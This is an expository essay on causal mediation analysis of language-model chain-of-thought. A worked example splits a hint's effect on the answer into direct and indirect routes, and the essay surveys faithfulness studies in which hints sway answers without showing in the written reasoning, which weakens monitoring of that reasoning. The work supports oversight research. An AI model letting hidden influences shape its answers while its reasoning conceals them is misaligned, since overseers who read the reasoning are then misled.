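# Natural direct and indirect effects of a question on a language model's answer through its chain-of-thought

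## Question, written reasoning and answer as a causal system

A chain-of-thought is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. The model may use this reasoning to reach the answer, as people usually assume, or it may get the answer from the question alone and write the reasoning alongside. Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator (the indirect effect), and how much does not (the direct effect). Here the question is the cause, the written reasoning is the mediator and the answer is the outcome. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) took this approach from work that Judea Pearl published in 2001 and applied it to twelve language models.

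Separating the two routes matters for oversight. Developers read a model's reasoning to catch mistakes and look for signs of aims that nobody gave it, but this is useful only to the extent that the reasoning influences the answer. If the question also affects the answer without going through the written reasoning, readers of the text cannot see that effect. Agreement between the reasoning and the answer is weak evidence that the model used the reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) includes tasks in which a model predicts what a short program returns. A model can write a correct trace of the program and still get the return value without using the trace, so the test alters one variable in the trace and checks whether the return value changes to match.

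Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes it as reflecting the intermediate information that the model relied on, and distinguishes it from validity, since a model can accurately report a bad argument. Paul and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires the model to use its reasoning steps reliably to reach a *correct* answer. Under that definition, a model that follows its own faulty steps to a wrong answer does not count as faithful, which seems a mistake if the purpose is oversight.

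### One token at a time

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, piece of a word, digit or symbol. A neural network uses the prompt and everything written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program appends that token to the text, gives the longer text back to the network, and repeats until the sampler draws an end-of-text token.

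Users can adjust the sampler. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a lower one concentrates them on the likeliest token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens, while top-p keeps the likeliest ones until their probabilities add up to p. At temperature zero the sampler always takes the likeliest token, so the same question produces the same text every time. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used temperature zero in all its experiments.

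Reasoning and answer both come out of this one loop, and the line between them is partly a convention. Many recent models write their reasoning between a pair of markers and then answer. With older ones the experimenter looks for a closing phrase such as "the correct option is". Write x for the question, c for the reasoning and y for the answer. Leaving aside the separate instruction in its formula, *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) factors the probability of the pair as

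p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

where each factor is itself a product with one term per token. The factor p(y | x, c) is what makes experiments possible. It has a value for any question and any reasoning, including reasoning that the model would never have written for that question, because the network computes its probabilities from whatever text stands in front of it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) exploits this by placing a hint at the start of the model's reasoning. The model carries on from there as if it had written the hint itself.

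### The causal graph

A structural causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. In the definition that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give for neural networks, outside conditions set some variables at random, and every other variable follows from its inputs by a deterministic function. For a model that reasons before it answers, two functions are enough:

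C = f(x, U_C)

Y = g(x, C, U_Y)

The function f runs the generation loop from the question to the end of the reasoning, and g continues the same loop to the end of the answer. U_C is the set of random draws the sampler makes while the model writes its reasoning, and U_Y is the set it makes while the model writes its answer. Chatzi and colleagues treat the draws at different steps as independent, which makes U_C and U_Y independent. At temperature zero there are no random draws, so f and g don't depend on U_C or U_Y.

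Drawn as a graph, the two equations give three arrows:

- from question to reasoning, because f takes x;
- from reasoning to answer, because g takes C;
- from question to answer, because g takes x as well. The question is still there in the text when the model writes its answer, and the answer tokens can draw on it without going through the reasoning.

No arrow points backwards, since each token depends only on what stands to its left.

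The architecture permits all three arrows, but a given model may not use all of them on a given task. If the question has no direct effect on the answer and acts only through the reasoning, the result is a causal chain, which Bao and colleagues regard as the ideal. If the reasoning does not affect the answer, the question is a common cause of both, and the reasoning only explains an answer that was reached without it. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, add a fourth variable to the graph for models that think at length before writing a shorter explanation. Neither graph shows the hidden state, the internal activations that the model computes at each token and can use when it processes later tokens.

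An intervention replaces one of the functions with a constant. Setting C to a chosen text removes the arrow from the question to the reasoning, and the experimenter does this by pasting the text in. The arrows in this graph follow from the program, whereas an epidemiologist has to argue for each one. McGrath and colleagues remark that causal analysis of neural networks has almost the opposite difficulties from the usual kind, because the analyst knows the causal model down to each parameter and can intervene at will, but the parameters have no obvious meaning.

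Replacing part of a model's text does not by itself give a full counterfactual. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model asked for its favourite colour picks blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If "blue" is replaced with "purple" and the model continues with new random draws, it may thank the user for asking instead. Finding out what it would have written *in that very run* requires repeating the sampler's original draws as well, and the model then writes that purple is the colour of lavender. Chatzi and colleagues repeat the draws by writing the sampler as a fixed function of the probabilities and stored random numbers, a construction called Gumbel-Max. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same construction but infers the random numbers afterwards from the finished text.

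A model's probabilities do not determine which such function is the right one. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B 0.4, the sampler draws A, and some change to the text would have made the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. With the changed text, Gumbel-Max would be certain to draw A again, whereas a sampler that drew independently each time would draw B with probability 0.3. No one could tell the two samplers apart from ordinary output alone. The function is therefore a modelling choice, which affects claims about a single run at nonzero temperature but not the average answer to a given question over many runs.

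### An effect is a contrast between two questions

Statisticians define a causal effect by potential outcomes. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) considers a unit, such as a person, a classroom or a piece of equipment, and the two responses it would show under a treatment and under the alternative. The effect is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both responses on the same unit, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. In an example from Imbens and Rubin's textbook chapter *Causality*, someone who takes an aspirin can observe their headache an hour later, but not what it would have been like without the aspirin.

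Holland grants that a light switch comes close to an exception to the rule that one cannot observe the same unit under two treatments, because one can flick it both ways, provided that one flick does not affect the next. People rarely meet that condition, but a language model with frozen weights more or less does, since a run on one question does not affect the next run. At temperature zero, an experimenter can compare the model's answers to questions x₀ and x₁ directly. With random sampling, the two runs use different draws, so the experimenter has to compare averages, as statisticians do when they study treatments in people.

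Every experimenter must choose a second question to compare with the first, because, as Holland wrote, "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". *Causality* gives the example of "race", whose effect depends on whether the change is to the ethnicity on a curriculum vitae or to chromosomes at conception. Likewise, the effect of asking a model whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan is undefined until the experimenter specifies the other question.

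Paul and colleagues had GPT-4 write altered versions of their questions, removed the bad ones by hand, and generated reasoning for each version. In one example, they replaced Vulcan with Neptune. The reasoning for Vulcan describes gods of different elements from different mythologies, while the reasoning for Neptune describes two gods of the sea. The swap changes the correct answer from no to yes, so a competent model should change its answer, and a large total effect is desirable. The only uncertainty is whether the question affects the answer directly or through the reasoning.

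When the question is changed only in an attribute that should be irrelevant, such as the ethnicity on a CV the model is screening, any effect on the answer is a problem, whether it is direct or goes through the chain-of-thought.

Work on faithfulness most often compares a question with the same question plus a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use three hints: a sentence in which a Stanford professor favours some option, the same information in XML metadata, and black squares that mark the correct option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the real question. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists hints including a check mark after one option, an answer key that the user claims to have found online, and a comment reading "correct answer, do not show to LLM". Experimenters treat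 movement towards the hint as bias because the hint doesn't change the correct answer, though some of this movement may be reasonable. A professor's opinion is evidence, and so is a black square that has marked the right option in every example so far. Zaman and Srivastava found that the direct effect was generally the larger one for the metadata, and the indirect effect for the squares.

Bao and colleagues show that whether an instruction has a detectable direct effect on the answer depends on how the instruction is changed. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 600 logic questions from the LogiQA dataset, fixed the reasoning to what the model had written under the default instruction, and altered only the instruction. Accuracy was 0.480 with the default instruction and 0.473 with a paraphrase, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding "I think the correct option is", followed by a wrong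 option, lowered accuracy to 0.433, which was significant at the 0.01 level. A finding of no direct effect therefore applies only to the change tested.

A paraphrase is still useful as a control. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) pairs each edit that changes a value in the task, and therefore the correct answer, with a placebo edit that preserves the meaning. If the placebo also changes the answers, some of the apparent effect comes from editing itself.

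Experimenters can also test a different contrast by keeping the question fixed and changing or deleting the reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) compares removing a model's reasoning with changing the evidence the reasoning was about, using the same traces for both. It concludes that how the model responds when trace and evidence conflict cannot be inferred from how much the trace contributes.

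### Scales for the answer

An effect is a difference, so the answer has to be expressed as a number. Three scales are commonly used, and each loses some information about the answer.

The finest measure is the probability of one particular answer. Zaman and Srivastava record the probability that the model gives to the hinted option, which registers shifts too small to change the final choice. This does not show where the probability came from, so they also track the summed probability of the other options. A change in one figure need not be matched by an opposite change in the other, because the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, including tokens that are not options. The probability can also be estimated by sampling the answer repeatedly and counting how often each option appears. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) does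 this with 30 samples at each point of measurement. If an answer's true probability is 0.5, an estimate from 30 samples has a standard error of about 0.09, so a single estimate is rough.

Both Paul and colleagues and Bao and colleagues measure effects by accuracy, which is easy to compute but can mislead. If changing the question makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the measured effect is zero even though twenty answers changed. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a switch to the hinted option from a switch to another wrong option. After an entity swap, the original and altered questions each have their own correct answer, and the experimenter has to decide which one counts.

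The size of a drop in accuracy also depends on the model's starting accuracy. Fu and colleagues give the example of two models that fall to 0 under the same intervention, one from 0.9 and the other from 0.7. Both lose all their accuracy, but the raw effects differ. Dividing each effect by the largest effect possible for that model makes both 100 percent, though they warn that the ratio is still not comparable across different kinds of intervention. They also count any rise in accuracy as zero, on the grounds that their interventions can only do harm, so an intervention that helped would be recorded as having no effect.

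The crudest scale records only whether the answer changed. If the model gives the more probable of two options, raising the hinted option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a full change, while raising it from 0.02 to 0.45 counts as none. Random sampling creates a worse problem because answers can change even when the question does not. A model that gives one of two answers with probability 0.7 will disagree with itself in 42 percent of pairs of runs on the identical question, so any rate of changed answers should be reported with this baseline. The scoring of missing answers also matters. In its main analysis, *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* scores a response with no readable answer as a failure to follow the edit, and reports that this gives a larger estimated gap than treating such responses as missing.

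## Controlled and natural effects on a worked example

In this example, a model chooses between options A and B. Question 0 is the bare question, and question 1 is the same question with a hint that points to B. Before answering, the model writes reasoning that argues either for A or for B. Actual reasoning can take any wording, but the example simplifies it to these two kinds so that the arithmetic is easy to follow by hand.

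This imaginary model argues for B with probability 0.2 under question 0 and 0.7 under question 1. The probability that it then answers B depends on both the question and the reasoning:

| Probability of answering B | Reasoning argues for A | Reasoning argues for B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 0 (no hint) | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Question 1 (hint at B) | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The model usually gives the answer its reasoning supports. But the hint makes B more likely whichever answer the reasoning supports, so some of the hint's effect must bypass the reasoning.

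### The four averages

Let Y equal 1 when the model answers B and 0 when it answers A, so that the average of Y is the probability of B. Let C(x) be the model's reasoning for question x, and let Y(x, c) be its answer to question x given reasoning c. Then Y(x, C(x′)) is its answer to question x given its reasoning for question x′. When the two questions differ, this is a cross-world counterfactual, an outcome under two settings of the question at once. Some statisticians object to such outcomes on principle.

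As long as the sampler's draws for the answer are independent of its draws for the reasoning, the average is

E[Y(x, C(x′))] = Σ P(C = c | x′) · P(Y = 1 | x, c)

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning c. Question x′ determines how often each kind of reasoning occurs, and question x determines how the model answers once it has that reasoning. The four combinations are:

- question 0 with the reasoning for question 0: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.20
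- question 1 with the reasoning for question 1: 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.74
- question 1 with the reasoning for question 0: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.39
- question 0 with the reasoning for question 1: 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.575

Ordinary use of the model produces only the first two of these four numbers. Every effect below except the controlled one is a difference between two of the four.

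### Total, controlled and natural effects

The total effect lets the reasoning change along with the question:

TE = E[Y(x₁, C(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, C(x₀))] = 0.74 − 0.20 = 0.54

Adding the hint therefore raises the probability of answering B by 54 percentage points, by whatever route.

The controlled direct effect sets the reasoning to the same chosen value c under both questions:

CDE(c) = E[Y(x₁, c)] − E[Y(x₀, c)]

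The controlled direct effect is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 with reasoning that argues for A and 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 with reasoning that argues for B. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace contrasts of this form to a 1986 paper by Robins. They point out that a mediator with k levels has k controlled direct effects. There are two in this example, but a real chain-of-thought has one for every text that an experimenter could paste in.

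The natural direct effect also keeps the reasoning from responding to the change of question, but it leaves the reasoning as the model would have written it for question 0:

NDE = E[Y(x₁, C(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, C(x₀))] = 0.39 − 0.20 = 0.19

Robins and Greenland (1992) gave this definition in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* and called it the pure direct effect. They also showed that the usual way of estimating direct effects, adjusting for the intermediate variable, can give biased results. Pearl (2001) kept the definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* but called the effect "natural." He showed that when nothing confounds the cause and the mediator, the natural direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each value of the mediator occurs under the original setting. On question 0 the model argues for A in 80 percent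 of its runs, so the average is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.19, as before.

The natural indirect effect leaves the hint out of the question and changes only the reasoning, to what the model would have written had the hint been there:

NIE = E[Y(x₀, C(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, C(x₀))] = 0.575 − 0.20 = 0.375

Multiplying two effects gives the same figure. The hint raises the probability of B-reasoning by 0.5, and B-reasoning raises the probability of answering B by 0.75 when the question contains no hint.

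Pearl explains the two natural effects with sex discrimination in hiring, where sex is the cause, qualifications are the mediator and the decision to hire is the outcome. For male applicants, the natural direct effect is the expected change in hiring if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the expected change if men were trained to have the same qualifications as women, while employers still treated them as men. Pearl took the idea of the direct effect from the ruling of an American court that asked whether an employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

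Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. In an older example that Pearl repeats, a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which also cause thrombosis. A hint could work similarly if it made the model suspicious, so that its reasoning under question 1 always argued for A. With the rest of the example unchanged, the probability of answering B under question 1 would be 0.25, and the total effect would be only 0.05. The natural direct effect would still be 0.19, and the natural indirect effect would be −0.15, but an experimenter who looked only at the total effect might conclude that the hint barely mattered.

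### Why 0.19 and 0.375 add up to more than 0.54

The two natural effects sum to 0.565, which is 0.025 more than the total effect. They exceed it because of an interaction, in which the hint's effect on the answer depends on which answer the reasoning supports. The hint adds 0.20 to the probability of B with A-reasoning but only 0.15 with B-reasoning, a difference of −0.05.

The natural direct effect measures the hint's contribution with the reasoning for question 0, which is mostly A-reasoning. When the hint operates freely, it also moves half of all runs from A-reasoning to B-reasoning, where its direct contribution is smaller by 0.05. That costs 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and neither natural effect includes the loss, because each of them changes one thing while leaving the other as it was under question 0. Written out,

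TE − NDE − NIE = 0.54 − 0.19 − 0.375 = −0.025

If the bottom right entry of the table were 1.00 instead of 0.95, the hint would add 0.20 in both columns and there would be no interaction. The natural direct effect would be 0.20 and the natural indirect effect 0.375, which sum to the total effect of 0.575. The effects also sum this way in linear models without an interaction term, where social scientists had long added direct and indirect effects together. Pearl (2014) explains in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that in such models the natural direct effect also equals the controlled direct effect at every level of the mediator.

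Interactions can be much larger than the one in the example. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a case from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. The drug is useless without the activated proteins, so its direct effect is zero. The activated proteins are useless without the drug, so the drug's indirect effect is also zero, but its total effect is not. The same would happen if a model's reasoning supported B only when the question contained the hint, and the model answered B only when it had both the hint and reasoning that supported B. Both natural effects would be 0 and the total effect would be 1, so reporting only the natural effects would miss the hint's influence entirely.

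At the opposite extreme, the hint alone is enough to make the model answer B, and so is B-reasoning alone. Both natural effects are then 1, and so is the total effect. The worked example is a mild version of this case. When the reasoning supports B, the model is already likely to answer B, so the hint can raise that probability by less.

A finer accounting splits the total into four parts. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas, which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed, and *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives a short reading of each part. With A-reasoning as the reference level, the parts in the worked example are:

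- the controlled direct effect, 0.20, due to neither mediation nor interaction;
- the reference interaction, −0.05 × 0.2 = −0.01, due to interaction only, because the model argues for B in 20 percent of runs even without the hint;
- the mediated interaction, −0.05 × 0.5 = −0.025, due to both mediation and interaction;
- the pure indirect effect, 0.375, due to mediation only.

The four components sum to 0.54, and the first two make up the natural direct effect of 0.19. Choosing B-reasoning as the reference level changes the first two to 0.15 and 0.04 and leaves the other two unchanged.

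*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* describes the third part as lacking an easily understood meaning in medicine. Its meaning is fairly plain in the hint example. The hint changes the reasoning, and the changed reasoning affects the answer less when the question also contains the hint.

### Pure and total versions

Someone who wants a direct and an indirect effect that sum to the total has to assign the −0.025 to one of them. Robins and Greenland assigned it to the indirect effect. Alongside the pure direct effect they defined a total indirect effect, which changes the reasoning while the hint stays in the question:

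E[Y(x₁, C(x₁))] − E[Y(x₁, C(x₀))] = 0.74 − 0.39 = 0.35

Now the two effects add up to the total effect: 0.19 + 0.35 = 0.54. They always do, because the mean (here 0.39) is added in one effect and subtracted in the other, so it cancels.

One can equally well assign the interaction to the direct effect. The total direct effect adds the hint to the question while the reasoning is already what the model would write for question 1. It comes to 0.74 − 0.575 = 0.165, and 0.375 + 0.165 = 0.54. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses all four names, with "natural" added to each:

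| | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0.19 | 0.375 |
| Total | 0.165 | 0.35 |

A pure effect holds the other variable as it was under question 0, and a total effect holds it as it is under question 1. A pure effect and a total effect on the diagonal of the table sum to 0.54. The two pure effects sum to 0.025 more than this, and the two total effects sum to 0.025 less. The word "total" is a little misleading here, since each total effect is smaller than its pure version because it includes the interaction, which is negative in this example.

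The total direct and indirect effects are the pure effects of the reverse change with the sign flipped. Starting from question 1 and removing the hint gives a natural direct effect of 0.575 − 0.74 = −0.165 and a natural indirect effect of 0.39 − 0.74 = −0.35. Pearl's 2001 theorem uses this fact to express the total effect as the natural direct effect *minus* the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, which gives 0.19 − (−0.35) = 0.54 in this example.

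A study that adds a hint and a study that removes it can therefore report different splits for the same model. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, regard this as a paradox. In their example, blood pressure rises one for one with smoking, and heart disease depends on the product of the two. Applying Pearl's theorem, they attribute all of the effect of an increase in smoking to blood pressure, but none of the effect of a decrease. They also show that the splits for two successive steps need not add up to the split for both steps together. This would matter in a study that compares no hint with a weak hint, then a weak hint with a strong one.

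Their remedy is a set of new measures that change sign when the contrast is reversed and add up over successive steps when the cause is continuous. For a pair of questions, averaging the pure and total versions of each effect would give the same symmetry. The direct effect would be 0.1775 and the indirect effect 0.3625, which sum to 0.54. But the averages are harder to interpret because they don't describe the result of any one change to the model's inputs.

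Whether a published pair of direct and indirect effects should sum to the total effect depends on which versions the paper reports, and the names alone don't make this clear. Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects are both pure, so they should sum to the total effect only when there is no mediated interaction. Bo and Hu (2026), in *MediPFN*, a statistical method for estimating indirect effects, use "natural indirect effect" for the total version, so their pair sums to the total effect by construction. In the worked example, the natural indirect effect is 0.375 under Pearl's definition and 0.35 under Bo and Hu's, although the model is the same. The proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, therefore also differs.

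Pearl objected to the second convention in 2014. He argued that subtracting the direct effect from the total gives an indirect effect that is redundant and doesn't represent the same direction of change as the other two effects. This objection seems too strong if it means that the difference has no meaning of its own. Robins and Greenland's formula shows that 0.35 also measures how much the change in reasoning matters when the hint remains in the question. But Pearl is right that an exact sum isn't evidence of anything when the definitions guarantee it.

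Sampling error can also make the sum misleading. Suppose an experimenter estimates each of the four means from 100 separate runs and records only whether the model answered B. The estimated interaction then has a standard error of about 0.09, far larger than the interaction of 0.025. Reducing the standard error to half of 0.025 would take more than 5,000 runs for each mean. If the two pure effects miss the total by a few hundredths, the gap may therefore be due to sampling error rather than an interaction. A pure direct effect and a total indirect effect will sum exactly to the total however noisy the data, provided that both use the same estimate of the mean they share.

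In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models treat "Mia and Lin laughed", which implies that Mia laughed, differently from "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", which may describe a joint effort. Earlier studies had used differences in odds. Ban and colleagues instead measured the total effect by the logarithm of an odds ratio, and redefined the direct and indirect effects so that they would sum to it. Taking the logarithm would not guarantee this by itself. In the worked example, the log odds ratio is 2.43 for the total effect, 0.94 for the pure direct effect and 1.69 for the pure indirect effect, and the last two sum to 2.63. Replacing the pure indirect effect with the total indirect effect, 1.49, makes the sum equal the total effect of 2.43, and the same replacement works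 on the other scale.

### Why there is no controlled indirect effect

Holding the reasoning constant blocks the route through the reasoning and isolates the direct effect. An experimenter can't isolate the indirect effect in the same way, because the direct route from the question to the answer has no variable in between to hold constant, and holding the question constant would stop the reasoning from changing too. The natural indirect effect avoids this problem by giving the question two values, one for writing the reasoning and another for answering.

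Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect when the question and the reasoning don't interact, since the controlled direct effect is then the same for every reasoning and equals the natural one. In the worked example they do interact, so the remainder depends on which reasoning is held fixed: it is 0.34 with A-reasoning and 0.39 with B-reasoning. Neither value measures only the influence through the reasoning. Suppose the hint had no effect on the reasoning, so that the model argued for B with probability 0.2 under both questions. The indirect effect would be zero and the total effect would be 0.19, but subtracting the controlled direct effects of 0.20 and 0.15 would leave −0.01 and 0.04, which come entirely from the interaction.

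### Fixing the reasoning or following it

Controlled effects are useful to someone who intends to set the model's reasoning to a chosen text. For instance, a company might replace the model's reasoning with an approved text before letting it answer, and want to know how much a hint in the question could still influence the answer. The controlled direct effect for that text measures this influence. In the worked example it is 0.20 or 0.15, depending on the text. The effect is the same however often the model would have written that text unprompted.

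Natural effects describe the routes by which an influence ordinarily passes, and how much of it would remain if one route were closed. Pearl argued for them in 2001 because some policies disable a mechanism without setting any variable to a fixed value. In his example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. A manufacturer that wants to eliminate the headaches needs to know whether the drug would still work if each patient took as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Giving everyone the same dose of aspirin would not show this, because patients also take aspirin for headaches that the drug did not cause.

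A developer could disable either route in a language model in a similar way. The developer could have the model write its reasoning from a copy of the question without the hint, then answer the full question with that reasoning in its context. If the numbers are taken at face value, the hint's effect would fall from 0.54 to 0.19, the natural direct effect. Alternatively, the developer could show the hint while the model reasons and delete it before the model answers. This would leave an effect of 0.375, the natural indirect effect.

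Keeping the hint away from the reasoning removes 0.35 of the effect, while letting the hint act through the reasoning alone preserves 0.375. In 2014 Pearl described the first kind of quantity as the part of the response owed to mediation, and the second as the part explained by mediation. The relevant figure is 0.35 for a developer deciding whether to filter hints out of the reasoning stage, and 0.375 for someone who wants to know how much of the effect the reasoning could produce by itself. With a strong interaction, the difference between the two figures could change the developer's decision. For the model that answers B only when given both the hint and B-reasoning, the first figure is 1 and the second is 0.

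Controlled and natural direct effects are not interchangeable. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and who benefits from the treatment only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero for this patient, because without treatment there would have been no aspirin, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero. Likewise, the question may strongly affect a language model's answer when paired with reasoning that the model never writes for question 0. The controlled direct effect for that reasoning would be large but would contribute nothing to the natural direct effect. The natural direct effect can also be zero because controlled effects of opposite sign cancel. A natural direct effect of zero therefore doesn't imply that the controlled direct effects are zero, although if the controlled direct effect is zero for every possible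 reasoning, the natural direct effect must be zero as well.

Natural effects also depend on how the model reasons under question 0, whereas controlled effects depend only on how it answers. A change to the sampler might make the model argue for B in 60 percent of runs on question 0 instead of 20 percent, without changing how it answers after each kind of reasoning. The controlled direct effects would still be 0.20 and 0.15, but the natural direct effect would fall from 0.19 to 0.17. Richardson and Rotnitzky count it as an advantage that a natural effect is a single number, while controlled effects form a long list.

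A third way to read the phrase "the mediator remained unchanged" is to compare outcomes only among units whose mediator would have been the same under both treatments. For a language model, these would be the runs in which the reasoning comes out the same with and without the hint. Robins raised this idea in 1986 and criticised it in the same paper, because such effects can be positive from treatment level 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, yet negative from 0 to 2. The comparison is also impossible when the treatment changes every unit's mediator. This is a serious obstacle with free text, since a hint will usually alter at least a few words of the reasoning, and there may be no unchanged runs to compare.

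### Changing the reasoning under one question

Experiments that change the reasoning and leave the question alone measure

E[Y(x, c′)] − E[Y(x, c)]

for a single question x and two chosen texts. In the worked example, changing A-reasoning to B-reasoning raises the probability of answering B by 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 under question 0, and by 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 under question 1. These figures show how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They are not controlled direct effects, which change the question while the reasoning stays put, though Paul and colleagues use the word "controlled" in a sense of their own.

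The effects of editing the reasoning are not indirect effects either, because an edit skips the step from the question to the reasoning. The edit has an effect of 0.75, but the natural indirect effect is half that, 0.375, because the hint changes which side the reasoning takes in only half of all runs. If the hint never changed the reasoning, the effect of the edit would still be 0.75, but the natural indirect effect would be 0. If deleting a model's reasoning changes its answers, that is good evidence that the model uses the reasoning, but it doesn't show whether a particular hint works through that reasoning.

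With real text, a single multiplication can't convert one quantity into the other, because the natural indirect effect sums over all the texts the model might write, weighting each by how much the hint raises or lowers its probability. An experimenter who inserts an arithmetic error tests only one replacement, which may be nothing like the changes a hint produces. The model might correct the error and keep its answer, but follow reasoning in which the hint has subtly changed which facts appear.

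The question can affect the answer directly even when editing the reasoning has a large effect. Under question 1, swapping the reasoning changes the probability of B by 0.70, so the model relies on what it wrote. But with the A-reasoning held fixed, the hint still raises that probability from 0.05 to 0.25.

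## An answer to one question with the reasoning for another

The direct effect of 0.19 in the worked example depends on 0.39, the average of the cross-world counterfactual Y(x₁, C(x₀)). Statisticians also call this a nested counterfactual because it puts one hypothetical, the reasoning for question 0, inside another, the answer to question 1.

Combining the two hypotheticals requires a separate assumption, which *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) lists among the consistency assumptions. If the reasoning for question 0 would have been the text c, then Y(x₁, C(x₀)) must equal Y(x₁, c). That is, the answer must not depend on whether the model wrote the text itself or someone inserted it.

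### Why no trial shows it for one person

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, consider a trial that helps people give up smoking. Doctors check for high blood pressure after one year and count heart attacks after two. Suppose they want to know whether a particular man would have a heart attack if he kept smoking but had the blood pressure he would have had after quitting. To learn that blood pressure, they have to make him quit, so he can't also smoke through the same year.

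This is a harder version of Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference. An ordinary treatment effect compares two outcomes that different patients can show, so a trial can measure the average effect. Here no patient in either arm shows the outcome of interest, so even the average cannot be measured without further assumptions.

The doctors would have to make the man quit, record his blood pressure, return him to exactly the state he started in, and then have him smoke while they held his blood pressure at the recorded value. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, recount that Robins and Greenland described this design as a crossover trial without carryover effects. Such a trial is rarely possible in medicine, but it is possible with a language model whose weights are frozen.

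### The independence assumption and its critics

Investigators who can't run such a trial have to combine results from different people. The rules of probability give

P(Y(x₁, C(x₀)) = 1) = Σ P(Y(x₁, c) = 1 | C(x₀) = c) · P(C(x₀) = c)

but nobody can measure the first factor, since it conditions on what a person would have done in the other arm. Cross-world independence allows the investigator to delete that condition:

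Y(x₁, c) is independent of C(x₀), for every c

The assumption is that knowing which mediator value someone would have had under setting 0 gives no information about how they would respond to setting 1 with the mediator held at c. This lets us drop the condition, so both factors can come from ordinary experiments. The result is the weighted sum that gave 0.39, known as the mediation formula. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Pearl considered this assumption the key to identifying natural effects by experiment, because it allows results about the mediator from one trial to be combined with results about the outcome from another.

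Pearl's structural causal models imply the assumption. Each variable in these models has a random input, called its error term, that stays the same whatever values the variable's causes take. The error terms of different variables are independent. C(x₀) varies only with the mediator's error term and Y(x₁, c) only with the outcome's, so the two are independent.

The derivation is valid, so the dispute is about whether to accept models with independent errors. In 1986, Robins proposed a weaker kind of model, which assumes independence only between counterfactuals under the same setting of the cause. It implies that Y(x₁, c) is independent of C(x₁), but not that it is independent of C(x₀).

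In 2010 Robins and Richardson objected that no experiment could test the assumption that Pearl's models add to a weaker model. As Robins and colleagues restate the argument, a trial can test the weaker model by randomising both the cause and the mediator. If people assigned a mediator value fare differently from people who arrived at that value on their own, some hidden factor must affect both mediator and outcome. But no arm of that trial measures the outcome under setting 1 of the cause for people whose mediator under setting 0 is known. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise calls the added assumption stronger than the others because no physical experiment can ensure it.

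Some defenders of Pearl's models replied that it is hard to think of a realistic process that satisfies the weaker model but violates cross-world independence. Robins and colleagues answered with a hypothetical trial of ivermectin, a drug against river blindness. The cause is whether villagers enter the trial, the mediator is whether they take the drug, and the outcome is their eyesight. Inside the trial, the investigators assign the drug at random and run a clinic that treats a harmful side effect. Outside it, villagers have no clinic and decide whether to buy the drug from local shops.

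Some villagers are more willing than others to accept medical care. Outside the trial, this willingness affects who takes the drug, but it has no further effect on eyesight because there is no clinic to visit. Inside the trial, it affects who visits the clinic, and therefore eyesight, but not who takes the drug. Nothing confounds drug and eyesight in either setting. However, the natural direct effect combines drug-taking *outside* the trial with eyesight *inside* it, and willingness affects both. Randomising both entry and the drug would not reveal this problem, and the mediation formula would still give the wrong answer.

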